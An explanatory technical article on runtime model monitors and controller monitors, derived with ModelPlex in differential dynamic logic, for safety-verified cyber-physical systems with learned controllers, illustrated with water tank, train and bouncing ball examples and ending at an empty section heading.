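# Model monitors and controller monitors in the formal verification of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems

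## The controller, the plant and what a safety proof assumes

A cyber-physical system is a physical process joined to the software that controls it. Examples include trains with automatic braking, cars with adaptive cruise control and aircraft with collision avoidance. Engineers can build one mathematical model of the software and the physics together, and prove that this model never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. The proof covers the real machine only while the machine behaves as the model does. Two kinds of runtime test check this. A model monitor tests whether the verified model allows the change between two measured states, and a controller monitor tests a control decision before the machine carries it out. Both are most useful when a trained neural network makes the decisions, because nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in every situation.

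All these systems share the same feedback loop. A sensor measures the plant, which is the physical process under control together with the environment that acts on it. The controller reads the measurement and picks an action, and an actuator, such as a valve or a brake, carries it out. The plant responds, and the sensor measures again. The software acts at separate moments, while the plant changes continuously. A test drive covers only one of infinitely many sequences of decisions and disturbances, so engineers want proofs as well as tests.

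A cyber-physical system is learning-enabled when at least one component, usually the controller or the perception system, learned its behaviour from data. In current systems, learned components can make up most of the control loop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) traces information from physical sensors through neural perception to world models, reasoning and planning, and back to physical action. According to *ScenicProver* (2025), full verification of such systems has long been intractable because their components are black boxes and their environments are complex. One approach is to leave the learned component out of the proof and state exactly what the rest of the system requires of it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends a similar architecture, with explicit assurance boundaries around the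 learned components rather than a foundation model as the trusted core.

### Hybrid programs and the water tank

A statement of that kind needs a language that covers both software and physics. Hybrid programs use a few constructs to combine the discrete steps of a controller with differential equations for the plant. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is the logic for proving statements about these programs.

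| Hybrid program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of the term e |
| x := ∗ | gives x an arbitrary real number |
| ?Q | continues if the condition Q is true, and otherwise discards the run |
| α; β | runs α and then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α∗ | repeats α any number of times, including zero |
| {x′ = e & Q} | lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |

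A water tank from Mitsch and Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016), the paper on the method of that name for deriving monitors from dL models, shows how the constructs fit together. The tank holds at most m litres, x is the amount of water in it, and the controller sets the flow f in litres per second, positive for filling and negative for draining. The pipes can bring in or carry away at most one litre per second. A first attempt at the controller is

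f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ 1)

The assignment picks any number, and the test discards every run in which that number lies outside the limits. Together they describe a controller that may choose any flow between −1 and 1, without specifying how it chooses. This pairing is the usual way to express a restricted free choice, and *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) always follows the arbitrary assignment with a test.

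In the plant, the equation x′ = f makes the water level change at the rate of the chosen flow, and the condition x ≥ 0 keeps the level from becoming negative. This idealisation ignores disturbances in the pipes and the influence of the water level on the flow. Without a time limit, the plant could also run for any length of time before the controller acted again. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a clock t, which the controller resets to zero in each cycle, and let the plant run only while t ≤ ε. The controller then acts at least once every ε seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.

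One fault is left. With the tank full, a flow of 1 passes the test and the tank overflows. The controller knows that its next turn comes after ε seconds at the latest, so it can limit the inflow to what the remaining space will hold until then. The complete model is (ctrl; plant)∗, a loop of two parts. In ctrl, the controller picks a flow within the new limit and resets the clock:

f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε); t := 0

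In plant, the clock and the water level then run on together until the controller's next turn:

{t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}

For a tank of m = 10 litres and a cycle of ε = 2 seconds, the controller may pick any flow from −1 to 0.5 when the level is 9 litres. At 4 litres the upper limit is 3, three times what the pipe can deliver, because the new limit has replaced the old one of 1. This is harmless because the model still includes everything possible, and the added impossible behaviour only makes the proof cover more than it needs to.

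### The safety claim and its proof

The meaning of a hybrid program α is a set of pairs of states, written ρ(α). A pair belongs to the set if some run of α leads from its first state to its second. Two kinds of statement build on this. [α]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of α from there, and ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one. For the tank, with α standing for one cycle, the safety claim is

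0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [α∗] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)

This formula means that if the water level starts between empty and full, it is still between empty and full after any number of cycles. The differential equation may stop at any moment up to ε, so every level the water reaches mid-cycle is the end of some run, and the claim covers those moments too. The weaker statement ⟨α∗⟩ (x = m) is also true. It means that some run of the model fills the tank, but it leaves open whether any actual controller follows that run. Safety requires the first kind of statement, while monitors use the second, because a measured step fits a model if at least one run of the model could have produced it.

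No one can check infinitely many cycles one by one, so the proof uses an invariant, a condition J that holds at the start, that every cycle preserves, and that implies safety. If φ is the initial condition and ψ is the safety condition, this means proving three formulas in dL: φ → J, J → [α]J, and J → ψ. For the tank, 0 ≤ x ≤ m can serve as J. The first and third formulas are then immediate, since φ includes this condition and ψ requires nothing more.

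For the second formula, suppose that 0 ≤ x ≤ m, that the controller picks a flow f which passes the test, and that the plant then runs for r seconds, with 0 ≤ r ≤ ε. The new level is x⁺ = x + f·r. It cannot be negative, because the plant runs only while x ≥ 0. If f is zero or negative, the level has not risen, so x⁺ ≤ x ≤ m. If f is positive, then

x⁺ = x + f·r ≤ x + f·ε ≤ x + (m − x) = m

If the level is between 0 and m at the start of a cycle, it is therefore also in that range at the end, and by induction this holds for any number of cycles. At 9 litres, the largest permitted flow of 0.5 brings the level to exactly 10 after two seconds, and the test then permits no inflow in the next cycle.

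The induction holds for any length of time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) write in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that adaptive cruise control must be safe however long the trip lasts, whereas many methods for checking a neural controller together with its plant give guarantees that cover only seconds.

The upper bound in the safety claim follows from the limits the controller places on its actions, but the lower bound follows from an assumption, x ≥ 0, which the modeller wrote into the plant because a tank cannot hold a negative amount. That assumption is indisputable here. In a larger model, a similar condition might state that the road is level or that other drivers keep their lane, and the proof would succeed just as easily even if the condition were false.

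Proofs about models of realistic size are too long to check reliably by hand. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL that analyses the control program and the physics together. The correctness of its proofs depends only on a core of about 2,000 lines of code. Fulton et al. (2015) designed it this way so that users can add their own proof search strategies without having to trust them. In *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, Mitsch (2018) reports case studies that include the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X and obstacle avoidance by ground robots.

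### Why the proof covers an envelope

The controller in the tank model is a control envelope, meaning the set of all control actions that the verified model allows in a given state. It has no target level and no rule for choosing one flow over another, so nobody would install it. In *CESAR*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) define safe control envelopes as nondeterministic programs whose every execution is safe.

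Proving an envelope safe has several advantages over proving one controller safe. The envelope contains only what bears on safety, so it is much smaller than the production code, and engineers can use it to verify industrial controllers that are too complex to verify directly. One proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, so an engineer can replace or retrain the controller without changing the proof. For the tank, a controller that never uses more than half the permitted inflow needs no proof of its own, and neither does one that runs twice as often as the model requires.

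That last point is why envelopes suit learned components. In the cruise control model of Teuber and colleagues, full braking is always permitted, while coasting and other accelerations are permitted only under conditions on distance and relative speed. A controller that always braked would be safe but useless to the passengers. Within the envelope, a neural network can learn to improve comfort, save energy or keep up with the car in front, and the proof doesn't have to include any of these goals.

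Good envelopes are as permissive as safety allows, and finding their exact limits is often the hard part. A train model that Kabra and colleagues use has two actions, accelerating at a rate A and braking at a rate B, and the train at position p with speed v must not pass a point e on the track. The invariant is e − p > v²/(2B): the remaining distance exceeds the braking distance. Braking is always allowed. Acceleration is allowed only if, after one full cycle of T seconds at rate A, enough room for braking is still left:

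e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

For a train at 20 metres per second, with A and B at 1 metre per second squared and a cycle of one second, the braking distance is 200 metres, but the train needs 241 metres to be allowed to accelerate. Between those two distances, the train is safe but must brake. The invariant here is much stronger than the safety condition e − p > 0, as is normal. The two coincide in the tank example, which is unusually simple because the controller can stop the flow at once.

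An envelope can also be so strict that no action passes its test. The program then has no runs, so any claim about all of its runs is vacuously true, and a controller that permits nothing counts as provably safe. Kabra and colleagues therefore also require that at least one action be available in every state that satisfies the invariant. The tank meets this requirement, since f = 0 passes the test whenever x ≤ m. A later paper, *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), treats the search for envelopes as a game between the controller and its surroundings, in which an envelope is a winning policy that leaves as many moves open as possible.

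### From the model to the machine

Everything so far concerns a formal program. Applying the result to a real tank requires a further argument, whose premises should be stated separately. Here γ denotes the real system.

1. The model is safe: every run of α∗ that starts in a permitted initial state ends in a safe state.
2. Every behaviour of the real system is a behaviour of the model: ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α∗).
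3. Therefore the real system, started in a permitted initial state, is safe.

The argument is valid, and KeYmaera X can establish the first premise beyond reasonable doubt. The second premise is different because it concerns a physical object. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make the same distinction more generally. They separate abstract guarantees, which hold for a model and the data used to design it, from operational guarantees, which hold for a real system in its environment. An operational guarantee follows from an abstract one only under an assumption that links the two. They collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and tagged them by topic. Of the tags, 53.8% concerned modelling, including 14.3% that concerned the model's fidelity to the plant. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%, and explicit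 assumptions about neural components were rare, even though many of the systems contained them. The literature therefore relies heavily on the second premise but often doesn't state the parts of it that learning makes doubtful.

Two weaknesses lie outside the second premise, so a more accurate model does not fix them. Platzer's course slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* list them alongside mismatches between model and machine. First, the safety condition may leave out something the system needs to do. For example, an empty tank satisfies 0 ≤ x ≤ m even when a town needs water. Second, the initial condition may be so strict that nobody can ever start the system in a state the proof covers.

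The second premise can also fail because of the controller. Suppose the tank holds 9 litres and the installed software, perhaps a network trained to fill tanks quickly, opens the inlet fully. After two seconds at one litre per second, the tank would need to hold 11 litres. The envelope does not include this action, so the proof does not cover what follows. Software can also deviate from the model by acting late. If the tank starts at 9 litres and a busy processor lets a permitted flow of 0.5 litres per second run for three seconds, the level reaches 10.5 litres.

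The model can also be wrong about the plant, even when the controller obeys the envelope. If a worn valve lets in 0.2 litres per second more than commanded, the permitted flow of 0.5 becomes 0.7 and the level reaches 10.4 litres. Mitsch and Platzer list further causes: faults, disturbed actuators, physics that the modeller simplified to make the proof tractable, and unrealistically strong assumptions about nearby agents. Measurement errors involve both the controller and the plant. The program reads x directly, so the model assumes that the controller knows the true level. If the sensor shows 9 litres when there are 9.5, a controller that applies the rule correctly to that reading will again overfill the tank. This assumption is much larger when a camera and a neural network replace the float gauge.

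Some mismatches between the model and the real system are harmless. If the drain of an empty real tank stays open, the level remains at zero. The model has no corresponding run, because x′ = −1 would immediately take x below zero. A mismatch means that the proof no longer applies, whether or not harm follows.

Engineers can sometimes prove the second premise in advance for the controller, but not for the plant. They can inspect the controller's code or weights, so proving that it never leaves the envelope is a well-defined task, though a hard one for a neural network. Proving that one system stays within the behaviour of another requires an exact description of both, and the real tank has no exact description, only further models. A more detailed model would narrow the gap, but the proof would still assume that the real tank stays within that model's behaviour. The more detailed model would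 also be harder to verify, which is why engineers often prove their theorem about a simpler one.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) studies the conventional controller that steers a car along a planned path in Autoware, an open-source platform for autonomous driving. Ishii's first model followed the software closely, but it contained trigonometric functions that make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii therefore verified a simpler model, which leaves a gap between the proof and the software. In the simpler model, the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration within certain constraints, and the target point moves towards the car. The proof shows that a car in this model has a permitted speed whenever it reaches the target. It also shows, with a statement of the ⟨α⟩ kind, that some sequence of control choices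 brings the car there.

Ishii then recorded 163 simulated driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, cut the recordings into stretches that each end at a target point, and checked every stretch against the model's constraints. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed, 83.9% of the stretches in a lightweight simulator satisfied the starting condition and all constraints and reached the target. In AWSIM, a simulator with a physics engine, 77.3% did. No stretch that satisfied the starting condition and all constraints missed its target at any tolerance, which is consistent with the theorem. For the stretches that did not meet these conditions, the second premise did not hold, so the theorem did not apply. Most of them failed the starting condition or missed the target, while about 1% broke a constraint but still reached the target.

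These figures favour the proof somewhat, since the plant was a simulator in both cases. The check covered the starting condition and the constraints at each step, but it did not directly compare the car's measured motion with the model's differential equations. Whether the two match is part of the second premise. On a real road there is no source code for that part, and the only evidence about it comes from measurements taken while the car drives.

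## The model monitor, which tests whether an observed step fits the verified model

Measurements can test whether a machine behaves as its model does at each observed step, but they cannot establish that it always will. ModelPlex derives such tests, called model monitors, from a verified model by proof. Mitsch and Platzer presented it at a conference in 2014, and their longer 2016 journal article added full proofs and a better way of deriving the monitors.

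The model monitor runs at the start of each control cycle and compares the current state with the one recorded a cycle earlier. For the tank, a recorded state consists of the water level x, the flow f that the controller chose, and the clock t. If the verified model allows the change between the two states, the safety proof covers the new state. Otherwise, the proof no longer applies, and a simple verified fallback controller takes over.

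### Why watching safety or the invariant is not enough

A much simpler monitor would check only the safety condition, which for the tank is 0 ≤ x ≤ m. Platzer rejects this test in his slides because it fails only after the tank has overflowed, when the system is already unsafe.

Checking the invariant can give earlier warning than checking the safety condition, since the invariant is usually stronger and can fail while the system is still safe. But the proof shows only that a cycle that starts inside the invariant also ends inside it, so once the invariant is false, even the verified controller may be unable to prevent an accident. An invariant that still holds is also weak evidence that the system fits the model, because it describes only what stays true while the model runs, and a machine that behaves quite differently can satisfy it for some time.

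Suppose a tank holds 0.2 litres, with a maximum of m = 1 litre and a control cycle of ε = 2 seconds. The envelope permits an inflow of up to (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4 litres per second, and the controller picks 0.3. The model predicts a level of 0.8 litres after two seconds, but the sensor reads 0.9. This reading still satisfies the safety condition and the invariant, which are the same formula here. Yet the model is wrong about this tank, because the water rose at 0.35 litres per second instead of 0.3.

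If the extra inflow of 0.05 persists, the tank may overflow in the next cycle even though the controller obeys the envelope. At 0.9 litres, the largest inflow the controller may choose is 0.05. If it chooses that, the real inflow is 0.1, and the level reaches 1.1 litres two seconds later. A monitor that checks safety or the invariant raises its first alarm only after this overflow. Comparing the measured 0.9 litres with the predicted 0.8 would trigger the alarm one cycle earlier, while the controller can still drain the tank.

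Mitsch and Platzer simulated a disturbance of exactly this size in a tank with the same maximum and cycle. It began 12 seconds into the run, and the model monitor detected it at the next check, at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the level safe. A second monitor, which checked only the controller's decisions, did not detect the disturbance.

In the train example, the invariant is stronger than the safety condition, but monitoring it still gives a late warning. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second with 220 metres left, so it must brake, and its brakes slow it at 0.8 metres per second squared instead of the modelled 1. After one second, the model predicts a speed of 19 metres per second, but the speedometer shows 19.2. The invariant, which requires the remaining distance to exceed the modelled braking distance, holds at the first five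 one-second checks and fails at the sixth. By then, the train would need to decelerate at slightly more than 1 metre per second squared to stop in time, which even sound brakes could not achieve. After the first second, 0.92 would have been enough, and a backup brake might have made up the difference.

### The exact test

The safety argument needs every behaviour of the real system γ to be a behaviour of the model, ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α∗). Nobody can check this for all behaviours of γ, but one pair of measured states is a manageable case. If ν is the earlier state and ω the later one, the test is

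(ν, ω) ∈ ρ(α∗)

which means that at least one run of the model leads from ν to ω.

A set of pairs of states is a mathematical object that no program can look things up in, so ModelPlex first expresses the test as a dL formula. It introduces a new variable for each variable that the model changes, and marks it with a plus sign. The unmarked x stands for the earlier value and x⁺ for the later one. The formula is

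⟨α∗⟩ (x = x⁺)

where x = x⁺ is shorthand for one equation per variable. For the tank these are x = x⁺, f = f⁺ and t = t⁺.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the formula and the test on pairs are equivalent for any two states that agree on all variables the program leaves unchanged. The program neither reads nor writes x⁺, so x⁺ keeps its measured value throughout the run. If some run from ν ends with x = x⁺, every variable the program can change has reached its measured value. The other variables don't change and already agree in ν and ω, so the run ends in ω. Conversely, any run from ν to ω ends with x = x⁺.

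With [α∗] in place of ⟨α∗⟩, no measurement could pass, because the runs of an envelope end in many different states.

### From the exact test to arithmetic

A computer cannot directly evaluate ⟨α∗⟩(x = x⁺) while the tank is running. It would have to search through every number of cycles, every real number the controller might have chosen in each cycle, and every length of time the plant might have run, and solve a differential equation as well. But any formula F(x, x⁺) that implies this one is also a correct monitor, because whenever F is true, the model has a run from x to x⁺. ModelPlex therefore looks for an F that contains only arithmetic and comparisons.

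The synthesis algorithm starts from the verified claim φ → [α∗]ψ. It keeps the program, drops the initial condition φ, changes the box to a diamond and replaces the safety condition ψ with x = x⁺. A theorem prover then tries to prove the result. It cannot finish, because no proof could show in advance that every possible measurement fits the model. Each proof rule removes one construct of the program, until only arithmetic conditions remain. The prover discards those that are always true, and the rest, joined by "and", form the monitor. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study on safety rules for self-driving cars, describes the last stage as finishing the proof at runtime by plugging in the measurements.

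For the tank, whose model is (ctrl; plant)∗, the starting formula is

⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The prover removes the loop with the rule

⟨α⟩P → ⟨α∗⟩P

The new formula is stricter than the old one because it accepts a measured state only if the model can reach it in a single cycle, rather than in any number of cycles. For example, the formula with the loop accepts a step from 0.2 to 0.9 litres because two cycles of the model can produce it. An inflow of 0.05 for two seconds brings the level to 0.3, and an inflow of 0.3 for another two seconds brings it to 0.9. The controller resets the clock in every cycle, so the recorded clock value of 2 does not rule out the extra cycle. Without the loop, the formula rejects the step. The stricter formula is therefore more useful when the monitor runs once per cycle.

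Three further rules deal with the controller:

⟨α; β⟩P ↔ ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩P

⟨f := ∗⟩P ↔ ∃f P

⟨?Q⟩P ↔ Q ∧ P

The first splits a sequence into its parts. The second turns an arbitrary assignment into the statement that a suitable number exists, and the third turns a test into a condition. Applied to ctrl, which picks a flow, tests it and resets the clock, they give

∃f (−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ ⟨t := 0; plant⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺))

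Next comes the differential equation. At a constant flow f, the level after T seconds is x + f·T and the clock shows T. The plant can reach the measured state if some duration T leads there and the conditions x ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε hold at every moment s along the way:

∃f (−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ ∃T ≥ 0 (∀s (0 ≤ s ≤ T → x + f·s ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε) ∧ x + f·T = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ T = t⁺))

Only the quantifiers remain. The equations f = f⁺ and T = t⁺ leave a single candidate for each existential quantifier, so the prover substitutes the recorded values. The statement about all moments s also reduces to a few comparisons. The level changes along a straight line, so it is never negative if it is not negative at either end. The finished monitor is

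−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

For the step from 0.2 to 0.9 litres, with f⁺ = 0.3 and t⁺ = 2, every condition holds except the equation, which requires x⁺ to be 0.8. The monitor detects this mismatch only because the record includes the flow. If the record held only the level and the clock, the step would pass, because an inflow of 0.35 would explain it and is below the limit of 0.4. The first alarm would then come a cycle later, with the tank at 1.1 litres.

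Eliminating quantifiers is slow for larger models, since the time to decide formulas of real arithmetic can grow doubly exponentially with their size. ModelPlex does it once, before the system starts. At runtime the monitor only inserts numbers into the finished formula, which takes time proportional to the formula's length.

Mitsch and Platzer point out that it is easy to make mistakes when deriving the tank's monitor from the program by hand. The assignment t := 0 might lead someone to include the condition t⁺ = 0, but the clock keeps running after the reset, so the monitor would reject every step in which time passes. It is just as easy to check x ≥ 0 at one end of the step and forget to check it at the other.

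### A model that contains a choice

The tank's program has no choice operator ∪. When a program does contain one, the rule is ⟨α ∪ β⟩P ↔ ⟨α⟩P ∨ ⟨β⟩P, so the monitor becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or". In Platzer's slides the example is a bouncing ball with height x, velocity v and gravity g, which keeps a fraction c of its speed at each bounce:

{x′ = v, v′ = −g & x ≥ 0}; (?x = 0; v := −c·v ∪ ?x ≠ 0)

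If the ball is in the air at the end of the step, the monitor requires

x⁺ > 0 ∧ 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)² ∧ v⁺ ≤ v ∧ x ≥ 0

and if it has just bounced, the monitor requires

x⁺ = 0 ∧ 2gc²(x⁺ − x) = c²v² − (v⁺)² ∧ v⁺ ≥ −c·v ∧ x ≥ 0

This model has no clock, so the derivation eliminates the flight time and leaves a relation between height and velocity. Suppose g is 10, c is 0.5, and the ball starts at rest 5 metres up. It hits the ground at 10 metres per second and should rebound at 5, which makes both sides of the bounce equation −25. If the sensor measures an upward velocity of 6, the right-hand side is −36 and the monitor raises an alarm, because the ball is bouncier than the model allows.

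The inequality v⁺ ≤ v is easy to overlook, but without it the monitor would accept some motions that the model excludes. For example, a ball that falls at 10 metres per second just above the ground and is next seen at rest at a height of 5 metres satisfies the energy equation almost exactly. These are the states of a fall in reverse order. The inequality rules this out because gravity can only reduce the upward velocity while the ball is in flight.

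### How automatic the derivation is

The 2014 version of the method split the proof into many branches, with nearly identical conditions scattered across them. An unverified external algebra program then simplified the monitor, so the prover had to check the result again. The 2016 version rewrites the formula in place inside KeYmaera X, so the derivation itself proves that the monitor is correct.

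Mitsch and Platzer also prove that an algorithm can always construct the model monitor if the model consists of a controller followed by a plant, has no loops inside the main one, and uses differential equations with solutions that the prover can write down. In their evaluation, KeYmaera X derived a model monitor without human help only for the water tank. The monitors for cruise control and for a variable speed limit came from the older prover and needed manual steps. Mitsch and Platzer derived only a controller monitor for a ground robot, because its equations have no solution that the prover can write down.

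### The correctness theorem

The theorem connects the monitor to the safety proof. Let ν₀, ν₁, ν₂, … be the recorded states, and suppose for now that they differ only in variables that the model changes.

If φ → [α∗]ψ is valid, ν₀ satisfies φ, and each pair (νᵢ, νᵢ₊₁) with i < n satisfies ⟨α∗⟩(x = x⁺), then νₙ satisfies ψ.

The proof shows by induction that (ν₀, νₙ) belongs to ρ(α∗), meaning that the model could have produced the entire history up to νₙ. For n = 0, this holds because repeating α zero times leads from ν₀ to itself. Suppose that it holds for n and that the next check passes. Since the formula is equivalent to the test on pairs, some run of the model leads from νₙ to νₙ₊₁. Joining this run to the one from ν₀ to νₙ gives a run from ν₀ to νₙ₊₁. Every run of α∗ that starts in a state satisfying φ ends in a safe state. Since ν₀ satisfies φ, νₙ₊₁ is safe.

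The arithmetic formula implies ⟨α∗⟩(x = x⁺), so the theorem also holds for the monitor that runs. The same argument works with the invariant J in place of ψ. The invariant must hold when the next cycle starts, because the proof that the envelope's actions are safe assumes it. The *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the result as a proof about the real system, assembled from the proof about the model and the smaller proofs that the monitor supplies at runtime.

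The theorem does not depend on how the controller made its decision. The monitor receives f⁺ as a number, whether a short formula or a large neural network produced it. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) relies on this kind of check, because a learning system has to detect at runtime when it has left the conditions of its model.

### What the theorem assumes

The monitor offers no protection unless the safety proof is valid. The algorithm discards ψ at the start, so it will derive a monitor from an unsafe model just as it would from a safe one. The first attempt at the tank's controller allowed any flow between −1 and 1. A monitor derived from that model would accept an inflow of 0.5 for two seconds into a one-litre tank that already holds 0.8, and would raise no alarm when the level reached 1.8.

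The system must also start in a state that satisfies φ. Engineers can check this once, before they switch the system on, if they can measure everything φ mentions. After that, the checks must form an unbroken chain, in which each new state is compared with one that has already passed. The tank's monitor depends on this chain because it does not check x ≤ m directly. Suppose the level reached 1.3 litres during an unchecked step, and the controller then drains 0.2 litres per second for one second. The limit (m − x)/ε is −0.15, the chosen flow of −0.2 is below it, and the new level of 1.1 litres is what the model predicts, so every condition holds even though the tank is still too full.

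The theorem applies to true states, but a monitor receives only sensor readings. A harmless error of a millilitre is enough to violate the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺, so a monitor for real equipment must be derived from a model that includes measurement error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems in which not all variables can be measured exactly.

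The last assumption is that variables the model does not change stay constant. In its basic form, the theorem requires this of all such variables, even irrelevant ones such as the water's temperature. Mitsch and Platzer relax the requirement to cover only those that occur in the model, the safety condition or the monitor. For the tank, these still include m and ε. If an operator lowers the safe maximum from 1 litre to 0.7 during a run, a tank at 0.8 litres becomes unsafe even though the water has behaved normally. Engineers can detect such changes by adding the conditions m = m⁺ and ε = ε⁺ to the monitor.

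### False alarms and late alarms

The arithmetic formula implies the exact test but isn't equivalent to it, so the monitor never accepts a step that doesn't fit the model but can reject one that does. Most of the difference between the formula and the exact test comes from removing the loop. Suppose the one-litre tank fills from 0.2 to 0.8 litres in one cycle, then from 0.8 to 1 litre at 0.1 litres per second in the next, and the monitor misses the reading in between. Starting from 0.2 litres, the recorded flow of 0.1 litres per second over two seconds gives a level of 0.4 litres, not 1, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the model permits both cycles. The same problem occurs with the bouncing ball when the sensor takes its reading as the ball is on its way back up. The model needs one pass through the loop for the fall and the bounce and another for the rise, but the monitor allows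 only one.

Rounding is another source of false alarms. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that ModelPlex monitors compute with real numbers, so it is not obvious how a processor should execute them. Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic, which represents each real number by a lower and an upper bound that the machine can store. The monitor accepts x ≤ m only if the upper bound of x is at most the lower bound of m. The monitor can therefore reject a step that exact arithmetic would accept, but never the reverse.

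The monitor sometimes raises an alarm over a real but harmless mismatch with the model, for example when the drain of an empty tank stays open. Mitsch and Platzer take frequent violations as a sign that engineers should revise the model.

A step can also pass when something dangerous happened during it, because the theorem covers only the recorded states. Suppose the inlet is shut and the level is 0.8 litres at two successive checks. If a surge from the supply pipe raised the level to 1.1 litres between the checks and the excess then drained away, the monitor would not detect it. The safety proof covers the moments between checks only along paths that the model can take, and the real water took another path between the same two endpoints. Ruling this out requires a limit on how far the real plant can deviate from the model within one cycle.

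Timing is a more common problem. The table below shows the results of applying the monitor to the four faults described earlier for the ten-litre tank. Each case starts from a displayed level of 9 litres and has a two-second cycle.

| Fault | Recorded step | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The controller opens the inlet fully | f⁺ = 1, t⁺ = 2, x⁺ = 11 | f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, since the limit is 0.5 |
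| The controller acts one second late | f⁺ = 0.5, t⁺ = 3, x⁺ = 10.5 | t⁺ ≤ ε, since the limit is 2 |
| A worn valve lets in an extra 0.2 litres per second | f⁺ = 0.5, t⁺ = 2, x⁺ = 10.4 | x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺, since the model predicts 10 |
| The sensor shows half a litre too little | f⁺ = 0.5, t⁺ = 2, x⁺ = 10 (really 10.5) | none |

The monitor misses the faulty sensor because the two readings are consistent with each other. It detects the other three faults, but by then the tank holds more than 10 litres. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a state is safe only when all checks up to that point have passed. How much warning the monitor gives depends on how far the system was from its limit when the deviation began. With the worn valve and the late controller, the evidence appears only during the step. The open inlet could have been detected before the water rose, because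 the controller had chosen a flow of 1 before the valve moved, and the limit of 0.5 was already known.

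## The controller monitor and the fallback controller

A controller monitor makes that comparison before the command reaches the valve. The controller reads the sensors and picks a flow, and the monitor checks that choice against the control envelope. If the choice passes, it goes on to the valve. If it fails, a verified fallback controller supplies a different flow. In the example of the ten-litre tank holding 9 litres, the monitor would block the command to open the inlet fully.

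### Deriving the monitor by skipping the plant

The model monitor compares measurements from the start and the end of a cycle, so its formula has to describe how the water moved in between. When the controller has just made its decision, the water has not yet responded. ModelPlex can therefore start from the same formula and drop the differential equation. Once the prover has removed the loop and split the cycle into its two parts, the formula is

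⟨ctrl⟩⟨plant⟩ (x = x⁺)

Let H be the plant's domain constraint, the condition that stays true for as long as the differential equation runs. For the tank, H is x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε. The equation may run for any length of time, including zero seconds, provided that H is true at that moment. A run of zero seconds changes nothing, so anything true before it is also true after it. This gives a rule that Mitsch and Platzer call differential skip:

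H ∧ P → ⟨{x′ = e & H}⟩P

With x = x⁺ in place of P, the rule leads to the controller monitor:

⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ H)

Here x = x⁺ covers only the variables that the controller changes, which for the tank are f and t. The marked variables now hold the values directly after the decision rather than a cycle later. ModelPlex removes the assignments and the test with the same rules as in the model monitor, and the result is

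−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0

The condition t⁺ = 0 is correct here because the controller has just reset the clock, but it would be a mistake in the model monitor. This derivation does not require a solution of the differential equation, so it also works for the ground robot.

The monitor includes H because a safety claim of the form [α]P covers only the runs that α has. If a decision left the system in a state where H was false, the modelled plant would have no run from that state, and the claim would be vacuously true even though the real water would keep moving.

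### The theorem and its premise

Let ν be the state in which the controller starts and μ the state after its decision, before any valve moves. The two states differ only in variables that ctrl changes. For a model (ctrl; plant)∗ whose safety proof uses the invariant J, Mitsch and Platzer prove the following.

If ν satisfies J and the pair (ν, μ) satisfies ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ H), then ctrl has a run from ν to μ, μ satisfies J, and the plant has at least one run from μ.

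The first conclusion holds because the formula is equivalent to the test on pairs of states, as for the model monitor. The second holds because H is true in μ, so the plant can run for zero seconds there. The step from ν to μ is then a complete cycle of the model, and every cycle that starts inside J ends inside J. The third conclusion follows from the same zero-second run.

The run of ctrl from ν to μ, followed by any run of the plant from μ, forms a full cycle that started inside J. So if the water behaves as the model describes, it stays within the invariant until the controller next runs.

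All of this assumes that ν satisfies J, which the controller monitor does not establish. Suppose the train from the earlier example is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 200 metres to stop, but an earlier fault has left it only 150. If the controller brakes from then on, every decision passes the controller monitor because the envelope always permits braking, but the train still runs past the end point at 10 metres per second.

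The model monitor supplies the missing premise, because J is guaranteed to hold at the start of each cycle if every earlier check has passed. So in each cycle, the model monitor first checks the step that has just ended, then the controller decides, and then the controller monitor checks the decision.

The controller monitor detects only one of the four faults in the ten-litre tank, the open inlet. The late controller, the worn valve and the faulty sensor all involve a flow of 0.5, which the envelope permits at a displayed level of 9 litres.

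### The untrusted controller as a black box

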